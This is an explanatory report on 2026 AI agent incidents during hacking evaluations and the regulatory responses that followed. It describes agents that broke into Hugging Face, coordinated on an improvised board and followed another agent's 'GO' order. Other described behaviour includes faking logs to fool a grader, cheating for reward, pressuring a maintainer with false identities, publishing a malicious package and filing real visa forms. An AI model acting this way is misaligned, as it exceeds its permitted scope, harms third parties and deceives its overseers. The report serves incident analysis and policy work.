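The Hugging Face intrusion began with ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must attack a target program and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness in each target. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

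About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained access credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents four days later, when it found that they had collected credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

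The news led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had asked the models to find a flag in a fictional network and told them they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached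 by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem on 28 July. It had given agents a hacking challenge and internet access. *AI agents went rogue again*, in Scientific American, reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI said that all the attempts failed and that it knew of no resulting harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

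Outsiders discovered that, from 11 May to 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had stored results on DseWiki, a German site for software developers, and left answers and hints there for later agents. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

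The last event involved no hacking. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

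### A fault of the model

OpenAI came to blame the Hugging Face incident partly on its models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers want. The agents cheated to raise their scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent copied the hidden answer, and the high reward it received made similar behaviour more likely.

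The agents' written reasoning supports this description. One agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then cited the goal of finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined it, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope. They justified joining by saying that research into cheating would be widely useful and that they should help their "peers".

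Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test would be graded. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. It agrees that the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores, but still lists the search for solutions online as a main reason for it.

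The mistaken belief about the grader also explains the faked logs of agents' actions, which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and wherever the agents' reasoning discussed tampering, they were trying to fool the automated grader rather than people. That makes a plot against human overseers less likely, though a technique for deceiving a grader could also deceive a human investigator.

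This evidence is better at showing what the agents did than why they did it. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They agreed on the scope with the company, which chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had so much data that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them.

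A fault in the model also can't be the whole explanation, because the same model behaves differently in different settings. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. But when AISI tested seven models, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. This suggests the choice of model matters too, provided AISI ran each model a similar number of times.

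### A badly prepared test

Anthropic at first called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag, and in one exercise the fictional company had the same name as a real website. A model told it was in a simulation had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

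The false briefing explains how the attacks began, but not why some of them continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Only the unreleased model stopped, though Anthropic cautioned that the comparison was not controlled because the three models faced different exercises.

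A month later Anthropic changed its assessment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still cites a failure of operational security as a cause, but adds two alignment problems. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to keep a convenient belief. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do real harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic called this assessment preliminary.

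It also described an experiment on where such behaviour might come from. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but, as Anthropic says, the idea that it did so in the Claude incidents is a hypothesis.

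AISI's case is different because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which also notes that AISI had not "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing there. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

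The best evidence for blaming the tests is that so many agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30–40% of the targets could not be attacked successfully through the permitted weakness. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude could not reach its fictional target, and the visa applications began when a page did not load. In each case the agent could not finish the task as set but could reach something outside it.

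Differences between tests also make the published figures hard to compare. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found unauthorised access in about 0.004% of the runs it reviewed. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic was searching a large archive for tests that might have had it by accident. Most of the actions AISI recorded came from an Anthropic model, so the gap does not mean that Anthropic's models are 2,000 times safer. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

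### An attack

Hugging Face saw the event as an intrusion, because someone or something had entered its systems and taken credentials. The company had to shut the intruder out whatever its motives. OpenAI's first disclosure used similar language, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". This was the most useful description for the first few days, because the urgent work was the same as after any break-in.

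Classifying the incident as an attack looked less accurate as the investigation went on. None of the published investigations identifies anyone who wanted the harm or directed the agents to cause it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had told its agents to attack programs inside the test, but Hugging Face was not a permitted target.

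Many of the agents received instructions from other agents to attack Hugging Face. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent noted in its reasoning that the task did not cover Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have led them to treat such messages as legitimate orders. These messages complicate the American agencies' definition of a control incident, which depends on whether an operator or adversary instructed the agent. The agent that wrote "GO" was neither, so the intrusion still seems to qualify. The test would be much harder to apply if the message had come from another company's agent.

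### A company's responsibility

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, rejects the idea that an agent can be to blame. At an event in Austin on 25 September, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He also said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

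That factual claim comes close to describing Anthropic's three incidents, in which the prompt told Claude to break into a system and set no boundaries. It doesn't describe the Hugging Face intrusion, where the instructions ruled out the agents' approach, or the visa forms, where the model had been told to use a practice copy. Brinsa gives another counterexample, in which a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database in April despite explicit safety rules. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access it had been given.

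Ferguson's broader point, that companies should answer for the agents they run, does not depend on whether the agents obeyed. OpenAI chose the tasks, the safeguards and how long the agents could run. It also had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

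A company can be responsible for an incident under any of the other descriptions, because responsibility concerns who must answer for an event and not what caused it. An inquiry that concluded only that "the company did it" would be little better than one that concluded "pilot error", because it would not explain why a company with a working alarm let the test continue. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, seems to want an inquiry that looks for such explanations. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls on the government to examine systemic failures.

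Ferguson is right that words such as "rogue" can make an engineering decision sound like an employee's misconduct. But "tool" can also mislead if it suggests that instructions control an agent as reliably as a trigger controls a drill.

### Did the agents work as designed?

No developer wanted any of these events, so none of the agents worked as their developers intended. Whether they worked as designed varies more between incidents when the standard is what the developers wrote down or what training produced. The table also lists anything else that malfunctioned.

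| Event | Did the agents follow their instructions? | Did training produce the behaviour? | Other malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No | Probably in part | Unknown flaws in software at both companies |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Largely | Possibly | An internet connection that should have been closed |
| AISI's tests | Unclear, as AISI had not spelled out what was prohibited | Unknown | None reported |
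| DseWiki | Unknown | Possibly | Possible flaws in the site |
| Visa forms | No | Unknown | The practice form did not load |

AISI's tests are the best example of an as-designed incident, though strictly they were a near miss. AISI intended the internet connection to be open, no safeguard is known to have broken, and the agents pursued the goal they had been given. The specification did not list what the agents must not do.

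The other events fit only in part. Anthropic's test environment was supposed to be sealed and was not, which is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, even if a misunderstanding caused it. At Hugging Face, the agents exploited real software defects and broke a written rule. Like the Überlingen collision, the event combined malfunctions with decisions that made sense only on a mistaken view of the situation. Repairing the defects was necessary, but OpenAI had already repaired one set in early July, and the agents found others within days.

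The second question in the table is the hardest to answer usefully. "It worked as trained" doesn't explain an incident until someone identifies which part of the training caused it. OpenAI's graphs of rising cheating and Anthropic's experiment are early attempts to do this, both by the companies that did the training.

### Intent in American computer crime law

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders. One of its central offences is to access a computer "intentionally" without authorisation and obtain information from it. Another, for damaging computers, requires intent to cause the damage. Two others cover reckless or even accidental damage, but only if the person intended the unauthorised access.

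No such person is apparent in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to break into programs inside the test, which OpenAI was entitled to authorise. The agents produced reasoning that would be damaging evidence against a human defendant, but an agent is not a person under the Act, whose definition lists individuals, companies, government bodies and other entities. A court can convict a company, but normally by attributing an employee's state of mind to it, and there is no sign that any employee wanted to enter Hugging Face's systems.

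A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind. American courts treat this as equivalent to knowledge, but only if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The decision of 27 June does not seem to meet that standard. The responders knew agents were probing OpenAI's own network, and letting the test continue may have been careless, but carelessness is not enough. A company that ignored the same warning now, after the Hugging Face intrusion, would have a weaker defence.

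The DseWiki edits and the visa forms raise a different problem, because much of what the agents did there may not have been unauthorised access. Both sites invite the public to enter text.

Victims can sue under the Act, but they too must show a violation, and the Act expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. A company in Hugging Face's position would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim, which does not require intent, although many American courts restrict such claims when the losses are purely financial.

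It may be right that nobody faces prison for an event nobody intended. If the Act punished accidental intrusions, it could also cover a government tester such as AISI, and developers would have a strong reason not to review their old transcripts. This gap in the Act matters more for compensation and prevention, which depend on other laws. The FTC, for example, can generally act against unfair business practices without proving intent, though it must show substantial injury to consumers.

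### How labels affected who was told

How an organisation described an event affected who heard about it. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. At that stage it was odd behaviour in a research setting, and the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not learn of its significance. They treated that incident as a compromised server, repaired the server, told the software's vendor the next day, and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

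Outsiders learned of an event sooner once an organisation called it a security incident. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion publicly within days. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. The disclosure gave OpenAI something to compare with its own alerts on 19 July. AISI began its investigation within an hour of noticing unusual activity, according to Cyber Daily, and published its findings a week later.

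The label also influenced who investigated. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done on the two companies' networks, and METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. If OpenAI had continued to call it a cyber incident, as it did at first, it might never have involved METR and Redwood, and the public might still think that the agents were simply stealing answers.

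Most of the longest delays occurred before the company had noticed the incident, and so before anyone there could classify it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company found it only when it went looking in late July. Within three days, it had told Irregular and the organisations it could reach. In another case that Hoefer describes, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

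Companies also have reasons to prefer a mild label. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, helps someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Eurasia Review warns that if one company reports a "safety anomaly", another a "cyber incident" and a third a "research artifact", nobody will be able to compare the cases.

Requiring companies to tell anyone whose systems or staff an agent has reached without permission would avoid much of this, because the requirement would not depend on what the company called the event. Hugging Face, the wiki, the State Department and the Philadelphia police would all have had to be notified. But the requirement would have done little for the police unless Anthropic had also been checking its transcripts in July.

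## Which rules followed the AI agent incidents, and which causes they address

By early December 2026, the most detailed official response to the agent incidents was a set of voluntary practices. A White House task force was working on a reporting process, the European Commission and California were demanding information from developers, and legislators and researchers had proposed stronger rules. How much each measure helps depends on what caused the incidents. Better containment helps if the tests were badly prepared, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training.

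### The American practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) introduced the term "control incident" and covers every stage of handling one, from preparation to reporting. Much of its advice is about limiting what agents can reach, monitoring them and stopping them quickly. The parts on evidence, restarts and notification apply most directly to the mistakes of July.

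After an incident, developers should preserve whatever an investigation needs. According to National Law Review, this includes the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, and tamper-resistant logs that record the actions safeguards blocked. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. Another company's model would have been a useful check on the findings of Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who used one of the models under investigation.

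This advice helps only if the evidence still exists when someone notices the incident. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. If a customer's agent had sent it, the transcript might have been deleted before anyone looked for it, because Anthropic stores transcripts for 30 days by default.

Before restarting agents, developers should rebuild the environment from verified copies and check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and record the remaining risk they accept. The Vanguard USA adds that senior leaders have to be satisfied with that risk.

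Under these practices, OpenAI might not have resumed its hacking tests so soon after the security incident of 5 July. A replay alone could have given false reassurance, because it tests only the route that agents have already taken, and these agents soon found other flaws. The agencies also advise developers to check whether similar agents were involved. Such a check could have led the staff handling the July incident to the message board.

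For incidents during training, the agencies add that the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. A model penalised for reasoning about cheating, for example, can learn to hide the intention.

The agencies also want developers to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. They want developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA after meeting their legal duties. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it entered.

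National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A developer that restarted its agents without these checks might then find it harder to defend against a negligence claim, but only after someone had been harmed and sued.

Besides its separate guidance for attacks and possibly for unintended actions, NIST plans to study what logs should record and to bring together organisations that test highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Separate guidance makes sense for finding causes and preventing a recurrence, but it could get in the way in the first hours, because a victim in Hugging Face's position can't tell whether a person is directing the intruder. So both sets of guidance would need the same opening steps.

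ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop also wanted contracts between AI companies and their suppliers to include audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to provide evidence. It would have been easy to add a clause specifying whether Anthropic or its testing partner had to check the internet connection.

### The White House task force

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton called incident reporting a central priority and said the task force was considering making it mandatory. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days to write its report, which makes it due in mid-February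 2027. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is responsible for the protocols that AI companies would use to report incidents to the government.

Clayton has rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its developer. He said that after Anthropic's model submitted visa applications to the State Department, the government immediately told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence. The visa form was open to the public, so there may have been nothing to patch, though the demand would be sensible after a break-in.

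On 12 November the task force discussed progress on national reporting standards for AI developers, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical services could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the American law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats, was due to expire in December.

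The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. How much the bill would add depends on whether "security incident" includes an agent that exceeds its instructions without breaking into anything.

The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts to run. TechRadar counts 84 days between an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month, presumably counting from when it discovered the breach. If so, a 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have removed most of that month, but not the nearly eight weeks before discovery.

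### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, after the Hugging Face intrusion. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned the security of models, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Companies risk a fine for incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient.

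Accounts differ on whether these first requests were about the agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says they were, and that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the first requests in more general terms. She said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions on 6 November about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

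The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Reporting cannot solve that problem, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

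The two companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet found that either company broke the Act. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

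Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under this theory, the Commission could avoid arguing over whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a "serious incident", because the duty to assess risks applies even if no harm occurred. The theory does not settle whether the Act covers models still being tested. If the Commission succeeds, developers would have a reason to examine their test environments before running agents in them, as well as to write better reports afterwards.

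### California's subpoena

At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. He described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company, but did not name a law it might have broken. He argues that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models "either during model testing and development" or after release (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). That position is incompatible with a testing exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act, though Bonta would still need a Californian law that supports it.

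OpenAI told CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) that it looked forward to providing the information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and continued reviewing what its models had done. The subpoena could be most useful for finding out why staff let the tests continue after the alarm of 27 June, which the published investigations leave largely unexplained.

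Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, and an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Such a switch would have made little difference at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have stopped the test in June without one.

### Proposals for stronger reporting rules

OpenAI wants California to toughen SB 53. A more detailed set of proposals, for both the American states and the EU, comes from the research institute GovAI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, recommends that policymakers:

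1. require developers to report near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports;
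7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure other developers learn from them.

Covering incidents during training and evaluation would be the largest change. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) drew on rules for aviation, civilian nuclear power and hazardous biological research to call for mandatory reporting, but only of incidents after a model's deployment. The incidents involving Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's three victims would not have been covered, because they happened during tests.

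If the agents' traffic had carried an identifier that pointed to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called the company at once. But an agent that is already evading controls might remove the identifier, so the developer's network would have to add it somewhere the agent cannot reach. A criminal running an agent would leave the identifier out.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) focus on how California should implement its existing law. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks locking in poor rules but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. They propose letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. They say some early choices will matter for years, including which companies the rules cover,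 how detailed the companies' published safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort the incident information they receive.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say California will need more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials can check companies' claims about an incident only if they hear about it. Learning of the Hugging Face intrusion would have required a lower reporting threshold as well as better sorting of reports. GovAI's proposals would change the threshold, so they complement this advice.

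### An investigation board for AI

In September Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. It would create a five-member federal body, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI and other technologies, ExecutiveGov reports. The NTSB also has five members and no regulatory powers.

The NTSB's authority comes from its investigative powers and the rules that govern its reports and recommendations. It can enter an accident site, examine the wreckage and subpoena witnesses and records. Manufacturers and airlines may lend engineers to the investigation, but the board writes its own conclusions and decides what to publish. American law bars people from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. When the board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the secretary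 must reply in writing within 90 days.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion lasted six days, on a scope agreed with OpenAI, and had almost none of the NTSB's powers. A board with those powers could have investigated for months, demanded the training records and published its findings without OpenAI's approval. The closest American precedent in computing, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was much weaker than the NTSB. It was established in 2022 and could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

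A board modeled on the NTSB would still face two difficulties. Crash investigators can take wreckage to their own hangar, but investigators of an AI agent may need the developer's computers to run the model again, so the board would need a right to use them or money for its own. The NTSB also sends many of its recommendations to the FAA, which can turn them into orders. The United States has no equivalent regulator for the development of advanced AI models, so a company could ignore the board's recommendations. GovAI's seventh recommendation would address this by requiring the developer to plan its repairs and having someone check them. In the EU, the AI Office could do the checking.

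### Cost, secrecy and candour

Nobody can estimate the burden of mandatory near-miss reporting until lawmakers define a near miss. For 100,000 runs, a developer would file about 8,200 reports if every out-of-scope action counted, based on the rate in AISI's tests, but about four if only unauthorised access counted, based on the rate Anthropic found. Neither figure is a forecast, but a rule that covered every out-of-scope action would need a way to report minor ones in bulk.

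Full investigations would take more staff time per case. In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and puts the true number at more than 80. If each inquiry occupied six people for six months, 30 incidents would take 90 person-years and 80 would take 240. A board would have to choose its cases, and GovAI's wording about "sufficiently serious" incidents allows it to do so.

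Companies may also object that reports reveal security details, which is a fair concern because a transcript of a successful break-in can show others how to repeat it. The affected organisations need the details immediately, and other developers need a summary soon afterwards. The public can usually wait until the flaw is repaired. But a company should not be the only judge of what stays secret, because it might withhold facts that are merely embarrassing.

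A harder problem is that people report less candidly when the recipient can punish them. The AI Office receives incident reports and can also impose fines. OpenAI and Anthropic now face possible proceedings after disclosing incidents, and a less careful company might decide it is safer not to search its old transcripts. Lawyers will also make companies more cautious. National Law Review suggests that companies have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. Companies could then withhold the explanations that NIST and the NSA have asked for.

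American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A safe harbour for AI developers could similarly reduce fines for incidents that a company promptly reports, while leaving victims free to sue. It should not protect a company that saw a warning and carried on, because finding out why people ignored the warning is one of an inquiry's most important tasks.

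Legal protection does nothing about incidents that a company has not noticed. It would work better alongside a duty to check transcripts regularly, because the company could no longer protect itself by not looking for incidents.

### Which causes the measures reach

The table shows whether and how the main measures address four possible causes. "Acts" means the measure is a request or requirement that someone change the cause. "Informs" means it produces information that others could use. "Mixed" means it gives companies a reason to prevent incidents but also a reason not to look for them. The last column gives a judgement about what would have been different if the measure had already been in force.

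| Measure | Model behaviour | Test set-up | Third-party security | Company incentives | Probable difference in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October practices (voluntary) | Acts, after an incident in training | Acts | Informs | Little, unless courts use them | OpenAI might not have resumed its tests on 7 July |
| US reporting standards (in preparation) | Informs | Informs | Informs | Mixed | Earlier warnings, once a developer had noticed |
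| EU proceedings (not yet open) | Informs | Informs | No | Acts, but mixed for disclosure | Possibly more careful checks before testing |
| California's subpoena (served) | Informs | Informs | No | Acts | None beforehand; may reveal why OpenAI let the tests continue |
| Near-miss reports from testing (proposed) | Informs | Informs | No | Mixed | Officials might have known of the message board before the intrusion |
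| Agent identification (proposed) | No | No | Informs | Acts | Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI sooner |
| Safe harbour (proposed) | No | No | No | Acts | Little, because companies had not noticed most incidents |
| Independent inquiry with compulsory repairs (proposed) | Acts | Acts | Informs | Informs | None for the first incident; safer tests afterwards |

None of the measures would require the organisations that agents broke into to improve their security. According to KultureGeek, the attacks in Anthropic's incidents relied on fairly simple techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Stronger passwords would have helped against a person or an agent, and ordinary cybersecurity rules are the obvious place to require them. Such rules also have limits, because the agents at Hugging Face used flaws that nobody knew about, and the State Department could hardly have put a password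 on a form meant for the public.

The measures also do little about how models learn to cheat. The October practices address training mainly after something has gone wrong, and an independent inquiry would begin even later. If Anthropic's hypothesis is right and rewarding models for cheating on flawed tasks makes them reckless elsewhere, developers would need to find flawed tasks before training on them. No government has proposed a standard for this, perhaps because outsiders do not yet know how to write one. The AI Office could ask about it in its risk assessments even without a standard.

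Pressure to finish quickly is another cause that the measures barely address. Under the October practices, senior leaders decide whether the risk is low enough to restart, but they are also responsible for releasing the model. The agencies recommend working with outside auditors, but developers can ignore the auditors' advice. A rule requiring an outsider's agreement before restarting after a serious incident would address this pressure more directly, though it would also slow research, sometimes for no good reason.

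Checking containment before a restart is useful under more of the competing explanations than any other measure in the table. It catches an internet connection that should have been closed, and it limits what a model can do if training has made it reckless. It also requires managers to sign off on the decision. Telling affected organisations promptly is nearly as useful, because they can change their passwords and look for damage before anyone knows whether the model or the test was at fault.

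Both depend on someone noticing the incident. A site that an agent enters can keep its own records, and TechRadar's contributor recommends storing them where the agent cannot change them. In 2026 those records would have been useful under any of the four explanations. But they cannot replace the developer's checks, because a victim may not notice anything unusual in them.
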